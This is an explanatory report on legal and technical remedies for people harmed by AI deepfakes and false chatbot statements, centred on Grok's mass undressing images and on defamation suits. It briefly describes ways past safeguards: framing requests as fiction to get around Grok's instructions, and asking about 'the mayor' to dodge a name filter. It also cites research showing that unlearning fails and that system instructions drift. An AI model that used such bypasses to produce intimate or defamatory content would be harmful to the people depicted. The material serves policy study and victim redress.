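xAI has also sued a user who allegedly made child abuse images with Grok. Techdirt reports that it wants him to cover the cost of lawsuits by his victims. One of the lawsuits against xAI also appears to have been extended to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. That could raise a harder question, because Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model.

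In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing xAI, now called SpaceXSI, for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She wants a court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" that stop Grok from creating manipulated images of her. Such an order is the only remedy in this section aimed directly at preventing future images of a particular person.

A UK lawmaker is suing Musk's SpaceXSI over Grok images. The company says it removed the images that broke its rules, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). It argues that the other images cannot violate her privacy because reasonable viewers would recognize them as fictitious. If the court agrees, a developer could use an obvious "AI-generated" stamp as a defense.

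Minnesota has banned nudification tools themselves, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI has sued, saying the law violates freedom of speech. In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

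### Does Section 230 cover what a model generates?

Developers may try to rely on Section 230 in American lawsuits over AI output. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If Elena's colleague uploads a finished fake, he is the content provider and the social network is protected. If a model generates the fake from his photo and prompt, the developer may be a content provider too.

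The argument for protecting AI companies under Section 230 is that the user chooses the victim and asks for the nudity, while the model is a general tool that follows instructions. Collin Walke, a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expects courts to extend Section 230 as far as possible. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies that protection, but another senator blocked it.

The argument against Section 230 protection is that the model produces something the user did not have. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, thinks it does not cover chatbot output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects the argument that a model merely rearranges other people's words. People also build sentences from words they have learned, and the law still holds them responsible for what they say.

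Two decisions from March 2026 show when a court might deny a platform Section 230 protection for AI-generated content. The same judge issued both on the same day, and both concerned fraudulent investment ads on Facebook. According to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Section 230 protected Meta in *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained that its algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written text and made images for the ads. The judge refused to dismiss that case under Section 230 because the new material was Meta's own creation, even if the scammers had inspired it.

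Elena's case against a nudifier would arguably be stronger than *Bouck* because the model added the nude body that makes the image abusive. Her former colleague supplied only an innocent portrait, while the scammers in *Bouck* supplied the basic lie themselves.

Section 230 protection could also depend on how the product handles prompts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises companies that want this protection to avoid rewriting prompts in ways that steer the content. Asato says SpaceXSI has admitted that it rewrote users' requests and added graphic details. Section 230 does not apply to her British lawsuit, but an American plaintiff could use such an admission to argue that the company helped create the image.

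No US appeals court appears to have decided the question. A plaintiff who overcomes Section 230 still has to prove that the company broke some other law. The judge dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims. Deepfake victims would not face that obstacle, but they would have to prove, for example, that the developer was negligent or violated their privacy.

The Ninth Circuit held in *CA v. Meta* (2026) that companies cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies them immunity under Section 230. This makes early decisions on immunity more important. The circuit includes California, where many developers are based. A developer denied immunity there may have to hand over internal documents and go to trial before it can appeal, which gives it a reason to settle. A settlement would leave the legal question open for the next victim.

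## False statements, cloned voices and fake endorsements

If a chatbot tells parents that Elena lost an earlier job for misconduct, only the company that runs the chatbot can stop it from repeating the claim, and the company may not have a reliable way to do so.

### Why a false answer has no file

A language model writes its answer about Elena one word (or piece of a word) at a time rather than retrieving a stored sentence. It computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and changing the question changes the probabilities. An invented scandal is more likely in response to "Why did Elena leave her last school?" than to "Who is Elena?", which may produce a harmless answer.

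Some of these errors come from mixing up people who appear in the same texts. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions an earlier case in which ChatGPT presented a court reporter as a criminal, apparently because his name appeared alongside the crimes he had covered.

The claim can also change after a complaint. James Keene, an author who once worked undercover for the FBI, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 the summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He alleges that they then described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July 2026 and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September, which blocking the first statement would not have prevented.

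If one answer in 50 still repeats the claim after a correction, Elena would have a 36% chance of not seeing it in 50 attempts. She would have to ask 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and that would test only one wording of the question.

### What a developer can change

Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. If one of those pages contains the error, correcting the page can correct the answer. But the error may not be on any page. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, lost customers after an AI Overview included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes four sources cited in the overview, none of which supported the claim.

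A filter that stops a chatbot from writing a person's name is a crude remedy. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT described him as a convicted briber. Hood had actually reported the bribery, and the filter blocked that information too. A name filter also affects everyone else with the same name, and users can get around it by asking about "the mayor". A filter that looks for the name together with the accusation blocks less legitimate text but misses paraphrases.

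Retraining the model on corrected data is expensive, and the new model may invent something else. "Unlearning" methods instead adjust an existing model's parameters to remove particular information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. The models then regained 88% of their original accuracy on other such facts, which could not be guessed from the first set. Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after compression to four bits per parameter, a common way to make models cheaper to run.

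Both tests concern information that a model had learned, and both used open models that are now old. An invented accusation is different because the model may have no stored "fact" to remove. A person asking an ordinary question also would not fine-tune the model first. The tests are still a good reason not to accept "we have removed it from the model" without evidence.

The easiest fix is a system instruction, hidden text that the company adds before the user's question, which could tell the model not to accuse Elena of misconduct. But *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li et al., 2024) reports that the models tested drifted from such instructions within eight rounds of conversation. A user who extracts the hidden text would also learn what the accusation was. And the company can't attach a list of every complainant to every question, so it would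 have to add the instruction only when her name comes up.

A provider could reasonably combine an instruction triggered by the person's name with a check of the finished answer against the disputed claim. Neither measure helps if someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

### The right to a correction in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, gives people rights over information about them, whether or not the information has harmed their reputation. Companies must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. People can demand that a company correct false data about them (rectification) or, on certain grounds, delete data (erasure). The right to erasure does not apply where freedom of expression requires keeping the data.

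A chatbot company, like a search engine, has one month to reply, or three in complex cases. It must explain any delay within the first month and give reasons if it refuses. A person who disputes the accuracy of data can also demand that the company restrict use of the data while it checks.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed by an Austrian privacy organization, tests these rights on a chatbot. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it correctly named his hometown and the number and sex of his children. When he complained, OpenAI sent a standard reply. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, to restrict the use of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

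OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). The false story stopped appearing once ChatGPT could search the web, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* notes the concern that it remains in the model. Heise online reports that, in response to an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, which apparently left people to choose between a false answer and no answer.

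European regulators disagree about whether the right covers the model itself or only its output. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data, so people can demand corrections to its output but not to its parameters. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, concluded later that year that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model. The output matters most to Elena, but a company that fixes only the output has to fix it again with every new version.

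Enforcement has been slow. In late November 2026, twenty months after the complaint, noyb still listed Holmen's case as pending. The Irish regulator had taken over as lead authority because OpenAI has its European establishment in Ireland. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, but a court annulled the fine, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close*. The Cross-Border Data Forum found no other final European decision about the period when ChatGPT launched. The one-month deadline is useful to cite in a letter, but nobody has shown that a regulator will enforce it over false statements generated by a chatbot.

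### Defamation suits in the United States

Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counted nine American defamation claims over AI output by June 2026. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not cover what an AI invents, so the cases depend mostly on ordinary defamation law.

Of the defamation suits against AI developers, *Walters v. OpenAI* went furthest, and OpenAI won. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, and it falsely named the radio host Mark Walters as an accused embezzler. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it makes mistakes,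 and he admitted that he never believed the claim (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The other two grounds were that Walters failed to show that OpenAI was at fault and that he failed to show he had suffered any damage.

Wolf River's case against Google is much stronger on damage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a complaint that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had published. The company estimates its total loss at $110 million to $210 million. It also appears not to be a public figure, and private plaintiffs generally need to prove only negligence. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late. No judgment appears to have followed.

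The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August, and he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. In October 2025 he sued Google over AI-generated accusations that he had committed rape, stalking and other crimes. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

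Starbuck could still lose after that ruling, because at this stage Delaware law requires only that success be possible. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss before losing, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* records. Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak, too. He relies on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge accepted this for now, but chatbots can make up numbers as well as accusations of crime.

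### What a complaint changes

Complaints matter because a public figure in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the false answer. Starbuck says he alerted Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and wrote to it on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over all came after the second letter.

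Adams treated those letters as possible evidence of malice if the responsible people at Google knew of the false claims, could have acted and did nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) considered the chatbot's "admissions" irrelevant, but also thought that continuing after notice might be enough to show malice. Keene makes a similar argument, saying that he complained to Google in May 2025 and received a private apology, yet false overviews kept appearing for more than a year.

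Google can reply that knowing one answer was false doesn't mean it knew the next would be. It also objected that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. That objection is serious because the available fixes work poorly. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter, which is very little time to change a model. The last came 66 days after the letter, which is harder to excuse. A developer that promptly tried several fixes and failed would be in a much better position than one that sent a standard reply.

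The letter's content also matters. Nobody has shown the court what Starbuck's letters said, so it is unclear whether they identified the claims that came later. Elena should quote the false statement and the question that produced it, give the date and the product, and state what is true. She should also describe the accusation in general terms ("any claim that I lost a job for misconduct"), because the next answer will probably be worded differently.

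In Germany, the Munich Regional Court went further in May 2026, holding Google directly liable for false AI Overviews that linked two publishing companies to fraud (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google had not corrected the claims after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International (2026). The court reasoned that the overviews use Google's own words and contain claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. Each violation of the court's interim injunction can cost Google up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). Google plans to appeal.

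According to Chambers' *Defamatory AI summaries*, the judges also said it was reasonable to expect Google at least to check automatically whether the linked pages support the summary. Such a check should catch errors like those in the Wolf River case, but not false claims that the summary accurately repeats from a linked page.

American courts have not settled whether a disclaimer is a defense. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports Google's argument in Keene's case that users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers. Wolf River's customers, however, evidently took AI Overviews as fact.

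### Matching a face or a voice

A cloned voice or fake video endorsement leaves a file, at least when someone posts it. Face and voice matching can find new fakes that a perceptual hash would miss, because it compares a person's face or voice rather than a particular image or recording.

The software turns a face into a template, a list of a few hundred numbers that stays similar across photos of the same person. Voice matching does the same with a recording. A common measure of the similarity between two templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

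similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 for two templates that point in the same direction. The company chooses a threshold above which it reports a match. YouTube opened a system of this type, called likeness detection, to creators in its Partner Program in October 2025:

1. **Enrolment.** The creator submits a photo ID and a short selfie video, from which YouTube makes a template.
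2. **Comparison.** YouTube scans new videos for the creator's face.
3. **Review.** The creator sees a list of possible matches, which can include genuine footage.
4. **Request.** The creator can ask YouTube to remove a video for privacy or copyright reasons, or leave it alone. YouTube then decides, taking into account whether the video is realistic and whether it is parody.

| | File hash | Face or voice template |
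|---|---|---|
| New fake of the same person | Usually missed | Can be found |
| Genuine footage of the person | Ignored unless someone hashed it | Also flagged |
| What the company holds | A code for one image | A code that can identify the person anywhere |
| Whose data it processes | Files that users upload | The face or voice of everyone in those files |

The last two rows show the privacy drawbacks. To find Elena, the host has to analyze the faces of people who never enrolled. If someone steals her template, she can't replace her face as she would a password. A stalker who enrolled in her name would receive a list of every video she appears in, which is a good reason for the ID check.

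False matches also create work. If a host compares 20 million new videos a day with Elena's template and one unrelated video in a million matches by chance, she would have 20 videos of strangers to review every day. As with hashes, a stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more fakes. Voices are even harder to match when a clip is short or has music over it.

Fake endorsements often run as advertisements, so the host can check them before anyone sees them and knows who paid for them. Meta compares faces in suspicious ads with the profile pictures of public figures and says it deletes the facial data after each comparison, which would limit the privacy risk. Because the comparison covers public figures, it doesn't help a teacher whose face is used to sell a tutoring scam to local parents. Nobody can run a similar check on a cloned voice in an ordinary phone call to a parent, because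 no host ever has the file.

### Rights in a likeness: the NO FAKES Act and Denmark

Copyright in a recording covers the recording, not the voice in it, so a voice clone that says new words usually doesn't infringe copyright. Some US states protect voices under their own laws. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that senators and representatives of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance.

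Its notice system resembles copyright law's. The person shown, or someone who holds the rights, would report the replica to the host. The host would have to remove it as soon as technically and practically feasible, and use a digital fingerprint of the file to block further uploads. The complainant could obtain a subpoena to identify the uploader. Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice could owe $25,000 or the actual damage, whichever is greater.

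The bill would also cover products designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of particular people, but it would mostly not cover general image or voice generators. The EFF objects that hosts would install filters that cannot recognize lawful speech. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026. If it lapses, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

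Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 as an amendment to its copyright law. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice published without their consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. Under the DSA, hosts would then have to treat such an imitation as illegal content after a proper notice. This would help people depicted in fakes that are neither sexual nor defamatory. The government planned for the rules to start on 31 March 2026, but anyone citing them should first check the current Danish statute to confirm that they are in force.

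### Consent controls in the generators

A developer can ask for consent before it generates anyone's likeness. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, users could record their face and voice and choose whether to let only themselves, people they approved, mutual contacts or everyone use them. They could also see and delete videos others made with their likeness, including unpublished drafts. Such access goes further than most complaint channels, because victims normally can't see what a generator produced until someone posts it.

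The controls did not stop users from making videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had never opted in. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he raised the matter with his union. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, so it is now mainly an example of how such controls can work.

Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Some only required the user to tick a box. Asking the user to read out a random sentence is harder to get around, because an old recording of the victim won't contain it.

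### Parody and news reports

A matching system can find a politician's face in a video but can't distinguish a fraud from a joke or a news report about the fraud. The NO FAKES Act and the Danish proposal both exempt satire and parody, and the American bill also exempts news reporting, so someone has to decide which videos qualify.

Whether a fake video misleads people can depend on how it is labeled. In July 2024, a YouTuber published a fake campaign ad, labeled as parody, in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself incompetent. Elon Musk then shared it on X without the label, so people who saw his post had to work out from the words that it was parody. California passed laws against deceptive election deepfakes soon afterwards, and the YouTuber challenged them. In 2025 a federal judge struck down one for violating freedom of speech and another because it conflicted with Section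 230.

Hosts therefore need to review the post as well as the file, and removing a file in one place should not automatically remove it everywhere. A broadcaster that shows ten seconds of a fake endorsement to warn viewers has a good reason to keep the clip online, unlike the scammer who bought the original ad.

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when someone disputes a true accusation. A politician convicted of fraud could claim that an accurate answer is false, and a developer that blocks every disputed claim would help to hide the conviction. To show that a statement is false, public figures can point to published records, but Elena would have to prove that she did not lose a job for misconduct, perhaps with a letter from her former school. The developer would then need someone to read it.

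## What model developers can do, and the complaint channels they offer

A developer that runs its own model can help Elena in ways no host can, most importantly by stopping the model from generating more pictures of her. Suppose the nudifier in her case is only a website that forwards every photo to a large developer's model, and she has found out which developer it is.

| What the developer can do | What data it needs | Where it fails |
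|---|---|---|
| Confirm that its model made the picture | Stored outputs, their hashes or a watermark | Deleted logs, stripped watermarks |
| Find other outputs that show her | Stored uploads and outputs, and a photo to compare | A different source photo; face searches scan everyone |
| Block further generation | A hash of the source photo, a face template or a name | New photos, namesakes, other companies' models |
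| Suspend the account | A link between the picture and an account | The user opens another account |
| Preserve evidence | Prompt, source photo, output, time, IP address | Automatic deletion before the complaint arrives |
| Warn apps built on the model | The access key that the app used | The app ignores the warning or changes supplier |
| Repair the safeguard | The request that got through | Reworded requests; other products with the same model |

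### Tracing a picture to a model

Logs are the best evidence of where a picture came from. If the developer stores its outputs or their perceptual hashes, it can compare them with the picture Elena sends, and a match also gives it the time, the prompt and the account. But developers delete logs, often for good privacy reasons. In 2025, OpenAI kept requests from outside apps for up to 30 days by default, and kept none for some business customers. Elena complained within three days, so logs kept for 30 days would still exist, but they would be gone by the time someone discovered a fake after six weeks. A developer could reduce this problem by deleting the pictures on schedule but keeping their hashes and the account numbers for longer.

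A watermark is stored in the picture file itself, so the developer can still use it to identify the model when the logs are gone. The simplest kind is a signed note in the file's metadata, which a screenshot removes. A more durable kind encodes a pattern in the pixels. Suppose the pattern has 64 bits. An unmarked picture matches about half of them by chance, so the developer might require 52 matches, which about one in four million unmarked pictures would reach. If cropping and recompression leave each bit correct only three quarters of the time, a genuine output matches 48 bits on average, and the detector usually misses it. A detected watermark is therefore strong evidence that the model made the picture, but the developer can conclude very little when none is detected.

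Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). Operators of nudify apps can still strip the marks to hide their supplier.

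The developer can start looking for other fakes of Elena without facial recognition. Nudifying requires a source photo, so the developer can hash the portrait on the school's website and search for every request in which someone uploaded it. The same hash can block future uploads. Neither the search nor the block works if the colleague switches to a holiday snapshot. A face template would catch that, but it raises the usual privacy problems of face matching and might also block Elena when she edits her own photos.

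Suspending the right account is harder when the user reaches the model through an app. The developer can see the nudifier app's access key, but only the app's operator knows which customer uploaded the portrait. The developer has much more leverage over the operator than Elena does, because it can demand that the operator ban that customer and keep the records, and can cut off the app if the operator refuses.

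Almost none of these measures work for an open-weight model. Its developer has no logs or accounts to check and can't recall downloaded copies. If separate code adds the watermark, users can delete that code. The developer can still ask model-hosting sites to remove sexual variants and train the next version more carefully. But Ding and colleagues note that models can generate child abuse images even after developers have filtered their training data.

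### Three million pictures in eleven days

Grok should have been the easiest case for redress. Users asked for pictures in public posts on X and Grok replied in public, so the prompt, the account and the output were all visible. Elon Musk's companies controlled the model, the app and the host.

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photos, including removing clothes and putting people in bikinis, according to Newswav. The best-known estimate of what followed comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated up to 9 January. CCDH estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including 23,000 of children. That is some 11,000 sexualized images an hour. At that rate,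 Grok would have generated about 546,000 more in the 48 hours that the US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives a host to delete one picture.

The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. Sampling error hardly affects the larger number, but the definition matters because "sexualized" covers much more than nudity, and the count does not establish that each picture shows a real person who objected.

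Other counts support the scale but show how much depends on what researchers look for:

- The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That fits CCDH's figure of almost two million pictures of women in eleven days.
- The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Computer Weekly reports that 81% of these people appeared to be women.
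- Fontana and colleagues, who counted only sexualized pictures of real people made at a user's request, found them in about 3% of their sample of conversations.

If that 3% applied to all 4.6 million images, the total would be around 140,000. This is only a rough lower estimate, because the samples differ in method as well as definition, but it would still be a very large number for any complaint system to handle.

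Grok was unusual mainly in its scale and in publishing the results itself. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis.

### Where Grok's targets could complain

A woman who found such a picture under her own post could report it to X, which had ignored all 25 nudity reports in the 2024 audit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules did not apply until May 2026 and probably don't cover bikini pictures. X was not among StopNCII's partners. Ofcom advised people to report content to the platform and to use the specialist services for intimate images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

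All these routes deal with pictures that already exist, and none would have made Grok refuse the next request about the same woman. In Europe she could have objected to the use of her personal data, but the company would have had a month to answer. If a picture was made privately in the separate Grok app, there was no post to report.

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an answer by 9 January. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, which made users easier to identify but did not stop the abuse. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X added technical blocks against undressing people. Malaysia and some other countries had banned Grok in the meantime, and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (OECD, 2026) says that new safety measures led some of them to lift their bans. X could evidently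 change the product within days once it decided to.

The repair was incomplete. Engadget reported that the separate app could still undress people after 14 January. In February, Reuters journalists got Grok to generate sexualized pictures even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). Lawyers for Jess Asato, the British MP suing xAI, found internal instructions that forbade Grok to help with crimes but set no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. If they are right, a user could get around the first instruction by calling the request fiction. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit pictures still on the platform.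 Those could be old pictures that nobody had removed, rather than newly generated ones.

One explanation is staffing. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. A team of that size could not have read many individual complaints.

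xAI says that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualized pictures of real people, and it has begun suing users who allegedly evade them.

### Eleven months of investigations

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new blocks "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also began an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

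In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content to finish sooner. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists no finding against X up to that point. It reports only one concrete change. X closed a gap that let accounts without an age check see pornography, but that gap was not directly related to the Grok reports.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. That seems right, because Grok posts its pictures on the platform. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case.

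These investigations may yet change how X handles safety, but they are no use to people seeking redress. X took 16 days to add its main blocks, and neither authority had reached a decision after ten months.

### Seven companies' complaint channels

The table below shows the routes that seven companies had published by late 2025. The wording on Meta's and X's deadlines comes from the 2026 study by Harlan and colleagues. Companies often revise these pages, so a complainant should check the current version.

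| Company | Can a non-user complain? | Main categories | Promised deadline | Appeal | Published statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, through a privacy portal | Personal data in answers, copyright | None known | For suspended users | Child abuse reports, government requests |
| Google | Yes, through its legal removal forms | Copyright, defamation, privacy, intimate images in search | None known | Varies by product | Copyright and government requests |
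| Anthropic | Yes, by email | Harmful output, personal data | None known | For suspended users | Banned accounts, appeals, child abuse reports |
| Meta | Yes, through a form for personal data in AI answers | Personal data; separate forms for posts | "As quickly as possible" for posts | For posts on its platforms | Content removed from its platforms |
| xAI | Yes, for posts on X and personal data | Intimate images on X, copyright, personal data | Notification after "a few days" on X | For X users | X's moderation figures; none known for Grok |
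| Midjourney (image generator) | Yes, by email | Copyright, personal data | None known | None known for complainants | None known |
| Hugging Face (model-hosting site) | Yes, by email | Models and data that break its rules, copyright | None known | For uploaders | None known |

Elena could write to any of the seven companies without being a customer, but she would have to fit her complaint into categories designed for other problems. On a privacy form, she would have to identify the answer that contains her data, and on a copyright form, a work that she owns. None of the companies appears to promise a depicted person that it will search its logs, block further pictures of her or tell her what it found.

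The appeals mostly protect users. A man whose account OpenAI suspends for making fake pictures of a woman can contest the suspension, but she has no clear way to contest a decision to leave his account open. The statistics also omit complaints from adults depicted in outputs, though they cover accounts, government requests and reports about children.

### Voluntary principles

In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, made commitments on image-based sexual abuse at the request of the White House. They promised to source their training data responsibly and protect it from such images. All except Common Crawl, which collects web pages but doesn't build models, also promised to test their models repeatedly and, where appropriate, to remove nude images from training data.

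These commitments make sense as prevention, since a model trained without nude images is worse at generating them. But they contain no complaint form, deadline or remedy, so they don't help someone already depicted in an AI-generated nude.

### When US law reaches a developer

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules, once in effect, clearly applied to nude pictures that Grok posted on X. The Act probably does not cover a chatbot or nudifier that shows its output only to the person who asked for it, unless the company adds a public gallery, a feed or shared links. Even then, the Act would not require the company to stop the model from making a new picture.

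State laws on creating sexual deepfakes look more promising, but Ding and colleagues found that several don't clearly define who counts as the creator. It could be the person who typed the prompt, the app or the developer.

Minnesota's law avoids that question by explicitly covering companies. Since 1 August 2026, it has prohibited website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic pictures that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo of an identifiable person. The fake of Elena fits this definition. Victims can also sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny.

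The law is now on hold. A district judge refused to suspend it in September, but the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted xAI an injunction on 2 October, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is little indication of whether the law will survive.

The free-speech objection is serious. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for nudifiers or Musk but considers the law far too broad. He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 because it punished only intentional sharing without consent and exempted journalism, medicine, art and research. The new law appears to depend on what the picture shows, regardless of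 whether the person shown consented. A narrower law with a consent test would be easier to defend, but developers would need a way to check consent.

### The UK's chatbot gap

Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services and services on which users share content with each other. Osborne Clarke explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if it interacts only with its own user, doesn't search several websites or databases, and doesn't generate pornography. Ofcom can therefore investigate Grok's posts on X, but Digital Watch reports that Ofcom can't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service.

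The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close this gap by extending duties to "AI services", but does not close it itself. The Act also makes it an offense for individuals or companies to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool for generating intimate images of people. Prosecutors could use this offense against a nudifier once it is in force. It is less clear how it would apply to a general image model whose safeguards someone has bypassed to produce a nude.

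### The EU ban and its duty to correct reported misuse

The EU has gone furthest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds nudification to the AI Act's prohibited practices, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal.

A company may not offer an AI system that generates realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, in either of two situations:

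1. Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

The second situation covers general image models. Its last words matter most to victims because, if Elena reports that a system digitally undressed her and the developer does nothing, her unanswered report becomes evidence that the system's safeguards are inadequate. The regulation's introductory text also lists "notice and action mechanisms" among the possible safeguards. Of these laws, the regulation comes closest to requiring developers to act on victims' complaints, but it sets no deadline and doesn't entitle Elena to a reply.

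The ban covers exposed buttocks, which the American definition omits, but it leaves a large gap because it does not cover pictures in which the person remains partly dressed and no intimate part is visible. Many of Grok's bikini pictures would therefore be lawful under it. Labelling a picture "AI-generated" should not help the company, because the ban depends on whether the body looks realistic.

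Open-weight developers must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how they released the model. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a European digital rights group, had argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text moves toward that position but does not exempt these developers. It leaves open what counts as a reasonable correction for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

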